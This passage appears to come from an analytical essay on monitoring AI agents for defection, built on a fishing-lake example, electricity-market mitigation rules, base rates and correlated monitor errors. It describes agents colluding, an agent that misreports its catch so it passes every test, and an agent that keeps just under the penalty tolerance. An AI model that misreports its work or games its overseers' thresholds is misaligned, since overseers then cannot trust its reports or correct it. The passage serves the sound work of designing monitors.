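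In other settings, a shortfall can be the offence. A power company can raise prices by holding back output, and it can also worsen congestion by producing at a loss. A version of NYISO's *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures* has a separate threshold for each. Outside congested areas, it covers withholding more than 10% of a generator's capability or 100 megawatts. It also covers energy scheduled at a price below 20% of the reference level, but only if this contributes to congestion. A monitor that needs to test both directions can likewise set a threshold and state the harm for each.

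### Reading the patterns

The agent that took 10 fish passes the frozen test and fails the retrained one. It may have failed to adapt, or it may have noticed the slowdown and kept its old catch because it gained by doing so. One catch can't show which, and if nobody announced the slowdown, the learning allowance covers the catch in either case. The next check is in the second period. The five agents took 25 fish and left 75, which grow to 93.75, so the retrained reference now takes only 2.75. The allowance has ended for an agent that can see both counts, so not knowing about the slowdown no longer excuses it if it takes 10 again.

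The agent that took 4 shows the opposite pattern, failing the two-sided frozen test and passing the retrained one. This suggests legitimate adaptation if the simulator is right, so the monitor should check the simulator next, which it can do with the same counts. With a growth factor of 1.5, the 75 remaining fish would have refilled the lake. The population reached only 93.75, so the optimistic simulator was wrong and the catch of 4 was correct.

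When an agent departs from its old behaviour, the monitor also has to determine whether the difference mattered. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting whether an agent's stored memories have changed its behaviour, compares paired runs in two ways. "Action drift" covers the agent's choice of tools, the details it gives them and the order of its steps. "Outcome drift" covers later effects on security and the task.

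The two retrained references disagree about the agent that took 7. They judge the same catch, so the disagreement is about the lake, and the monitor should measure its growth next. Once the count of 93.75 rules out the optimistic simulator, the flag from the correctly retrained reference stands. The human reference still clears the agent, because 7 is exactly 1 above 6. This suggests that careful people might have made nearly the same mistake, though it doesn't reduce the harm. Before excusing the agent for that reason, the monitor should check that the fishers had at least as much information as the agent.

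An agent that takes nothing passes every one-sided test, but the monitor should still find out why it took nothing. It may have broken down, or it may be leaving its share for a partner. If one company runs the agents that took 10 and 0, its agents took 10 fish in total when the rule allowed them 8. NYISO guards against this by also setting withholding thresholds for a company and its affiliates combined.

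An agent can also obey every rule while moving away from its approved behaviour. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent with six tools, all permitted. Between the approval period and the last 50 steps, low-risk reading and querying fell from 72% of its actions to 26%, and moderate-risk writing and sending rose from 20% to 70%. The rule checker found no violation, but a comparison with a snapshot taken at approval detected the change. Fernandez also proves that when a checker assesses actions one at a time, its pass-or-fail output can't show whether the overall pattern is still within what people approved.

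The simulation shows that such drift can happen, but not how often it happens or whether it is harmful. New work may require more writing and sending. The next step is therefore to run a consequence test, such as a debit, in the new conditions.

None of the four agents fails all five one-sided tests, but an agent that took 12 would, because it would exceed every reference by at least 2. Failing all five is the strongest evidence against an agent that a single period can give, since old habit, optimism about growth and ordinary human error would each have led to a smaller catch. The record itself would still need checking, because all five tests use the same count of the agent's catch and one counting error could make a compliant agent fail them all.

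For the same reason, passing every test is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that takes 10 and reports 4 passes all five one-sided tests. The references may also share an error. The retrained policy and the 80-fish rule both give 4 because they depend on the same estimate of growth, so if that estimate is wrong, both are wrong.

### Why a flag needs a base rate

The probability that a flagged agent defected depends on the base rate, which is the share of all agents that defect. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and a reference flags 80% of defectors and 10% of compliant agents. Out of 1,000 agents, it flags 40 of the 50 defectors and 95 of the 950 compliant agents. Only 40 of the 135 flagged agents, or about 30%, defected.

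Bayes' rule gives the same result for any rates:

P(defected, given a flag) = b × s / [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of defectors the reference flags, and f is the share of compliant agents it flags. These figures are illustrative, and a monitor would have to estimate its own from investigated cases.

*StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, makes this calculation for a base rate of 8.1%. A monitor built on a language model caught 95.4% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. A monitor that looked for fixed patterns caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78%, so only 8.9% of its alerts were correct. If the base rate were 1%, only about 15% of the language-model monitor's alerts would be correct.

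The mix of innocent cases also matters. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for agents that an attacker had taken over. When attacks made up 2% of cases, one detector that scored well on a standard ranking measure produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Several detectors also flagged innocent cases chosen to be difficult more often than ordinary ones, so the share of correct alerts means little unless the testers describe the innocent cases.

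After an environmental change, the innocent agents that are hardest to judge are those that have adapted. Suppose the two-sided frozen test used to flag 10% of compliant agents but now flags 80%, because most of them have changed their catch. If it still flags 80% of defectors, a flagged agent is no more likely to be a defector than any other agent, and the probability stays at the base rate of 5%. The monitor therefore has to re-estimate the false-alarm rate after the change. The base rate may also have changed, since scarcity can give agents more reason to defect.

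### What a second flag adds

Suppose a second reference has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's. On average, 32 of the 50 defectors and 9.5 of the 950 compliant agents get flags from both references. The probability that an agent with two flags defected is 32/41.5, or 77%.

But two references often share a simulator, a set of records or an assumption, so they tend to make the same errors. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the usual correction: multiply the two tests' rates and add their covariance, which measures how far their results move together. For two references that each flag a share p of some group, with a correlation of ρ between their flags, this becomes

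share with both flags = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The next table applies the formula separately to defectors and compliant agents, with the same ρ for both.

| Correlation ρ | Defectors with both flags | Compliant agents with both flags | Probability of defection after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 34 | 30.9 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 52.3 | 41% |
| 1 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second flag raises the probability only from 30% to 41%. At a correlation of 1, it adds nothing because the references always agree. If one reference flags an agent and the other clears it, the probability falls to about 9%. More similar references disagree less often, but in this example the probability after a disagreement is the same for any correlation below 1.

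Medical tests show how large the effect can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports data on 1,309 patients who took the same bowel-cancer test twice, 10 of whom had cancer. Of the 138 patients who tested positive the first time, 9 (6.5%) had cancer. If the errors had been independent, about 40% of the patients who tested positive twice would have had cancer. Only 8 of those 71 patients (11%) did, because 63 patients without cancer tested positive both times, compared with the 11 or so expected if errors were independent.

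Language models that serve as judges also repeat each other's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. They estimate the number of independent judges that a group is worth as

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation]

The errors of ten judges built from smaller open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but on one dataset their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Using models from different companies therefore did little to prevent shared errors. Mixing six leading models with five smaller ones helped more, raising the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.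 In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

These studies tested judges of text, so their correlations don't carry over to references for an agent's conduct. To illustrate the scale, though, under the formula five references with an average error correlation of 0.5 would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number describes lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

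After a first flag, the monitor should therefore choose a check that could fail for different reasons than the first. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* gives the same advice to doctors, who learn more from a different test than from repeating the one that came back positive. In the lake example, another training run in the same simulator would add little, so an independent count of the fish or a comparison with people who fished elsewhere would be more useful.

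### Published audits that combine baselines

A limited search found no published monitoring or audit procedure from 2025 or 2026 that applies frozen, retrained and human references to the same record. Some published methods do part of this. Fernandez uses a frozen snapshot with a rule checker, and *DriftGuard* combines two measures of departure.

The COLOSSEUM audit comes closest, because Nakamura and colleagues score both a team's actions and its messages. They call collusion direct if it appears in both, attempted if it appears only in messages, and hidden if it appears only in actions. Across the 19 models, the two scores had a weak negative correlation, so a high score on one did not predict a high score on the other. They treat this correlation as exploratory. Their method also assumes the auditor already knows which agents might be colluding.

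Sivachandran and Paleja give several definitions of defection but treat them as alternatives. One flags an agent when its reward exceeds the others' average by an unusually large amount compared with its own history. The user chooses what share of periods counts as unusual. If that share is 10%, the test will flag roughly one period in ten even when nobody defects, so a monitor couldn't use the number of flags to estimate how often agents defect.

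### Matching references to purposes

A flag can start a review, help to explain a problem or lead to a penalty. The monitor should act when the probability of defection times the harm from missing it exceeds the probability of compliance times the harm from a false alarm. If an unnecessary review does a twentieth as much harm as a missed defection, a probability of 5% is enough. If penalising a compliant agent does nine times as much harm as letting a defector go, the probability has to exceed 90%. With the earlier error rates, one flag justifies the review, but the penalty requires three independent flags, which raise the probability of defection to 96%.

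The table proposes references for each purpose.

| Purpose | References to use | Costlier error | Who holds them | When they may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | Frozen and simple rules | Missed defection | The monitoring team | After an independent measurement confirms that the environment changed |
| Diagnosis | All of them, with several simulators | Neither by default, since both lead to the wrong repair | The analysts, who save every version | Whenever new evidence arrives, with a rerun of affected cases |
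| Sanction | A published rule, or a reference fixed beforehand | False alarm | A body independent of the developer and the monitoring team | For future conduct only, after notice |

For an early alarm, the monitor can start a review when either of two references flags an agent. If the references' errors are independent, this catches 48 of the 50 defectors but also sends about 180 compliant agents to review. The two-sided frozen test is useful here because a short review does little harm to the agent that took 4. But the frozen test will never flag an agent that keeps taking 10, so the monitor also needs an alarm for the lake, such as one triggered when the stock fails to refill.

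The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that reads a model's internal activity for signs that the agent is about to leak information. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of calls, but 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. Reviewing the flagged calls might be manageable, but stopping the agent at its first flag would have halted most episodes. Similarly, if a reference wrongly flags a compliant fishing agent in 5% of periods, independently each time, the agent has a 64% chance of at least one flag in 20 periods.

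The analysts should report the disagreements between references instead of reducing them to a vote. A vote would have favoured the agent that took 7 fish, by three references to two, although its catch was 3 fish too high. The disagreement came from a wrong growth factor, and correcting it changed the verdict.

*Market Power and Mitigation in US Energy Markets* (2019), a set of slides from the federal energy regulator FERC, describes two tests that some American electricity markets use before replacing a seller's offer. An offer fails the conduct test if it exceeds its reference level by a set amount, such as $100 per megawatt-hour or 300%. The operator then applies an impact test, which the offer fails if it raised the market price by more than a set limit. The operator replaces the offer with the reference level only if it fails both tests.

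The same sequence could be used for the lake. If the others follow the retrained reference, they lose 6 fish when an agent catches 10 and 3 fish when it catches 7. With an impact limit of 5, only the catch of 10 could lead to a penalty. Even the agent that catches 10 should not be penalized in the first period, because the learning allowance still covers it.

Penalties can also change what agents do. FERC (2020) notes that if generators think the rules are too strict, they may set their offers to avoid intervention rather than to reflect their costs. An AI agent that learns from penalties might take 1 fish more than the reference in every period and never exceed the tolerance. The running total of debits described earlier would still detect this.

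### Holding and updating a reference

If the monitor can switch references after seeing an agent's catch, it can choose almost any verdict. For the catch of 7, for example, it could use the rule to condemn the agent or the human figure to clear the agent. The monitor should therefore rank the references before the agent acts.

NYISO sets out such an order for its reference levels. For most offers, it starts with the generator's own accepted bids in competitive periods over the past 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices. If there isn't enough data, it uses market prices at the generator's location during the lowest-priced half of the hours when it ran. Next is a level agreed in consultation with the owner, but only if the consultation took place before the conduct under examination. If none of these works, NYISO estimates costs itself or averages the competitive bids of similar plants.

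The bid-based reference is the lower of the mean and the median of a generator's accepted bids. For bids of $20, $20, $20 and $80, the mean is $35 and the median is $20, so the reference is $20. A few high bids therefore can't raise the reference, although a long run of them could. To limit that effect, the operator may exclude bids that would move the reference far from the generator's marginal cost (the cost of producing a little more power).

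For each version of a reference, the holder should save the policy or rule, the data and simulator behind it, the objective, the tolerance and the date it took effect. The holder should also record which version was used for each verdict. Before a new version takes effect, the holder should run it on old cases alongside the current one and explain any verdict that changes. If the new version clears many past defectors, the environment may have changed, or the new version may incorporate their behavior.

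Fernandez avoids that second danger by assuming that nobody updates the snapshot, but this has the usual drawback of a fixed baseline after a permanent change. A monitor can keep the original snapshot for comparison and issue a new version when independent measurements show that the environment has changed. Developer complaints or a rise in alerts can justify making those measurements, but not changing the reference without them.

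A stricter version shouldn't apply to earlier conduct. If "take at most 10 each" was the only rule in force during the first period, the monitor can't fairly penalise a catch of 10 under a rule it wrote afterwards. It can still use the new rule to measure the damage and warn the agent. But corrections in the agent's favour should apply to earlier conduct. If a better count shows that the growth estimate behind a penalty was too low, the holder should reopen the case.
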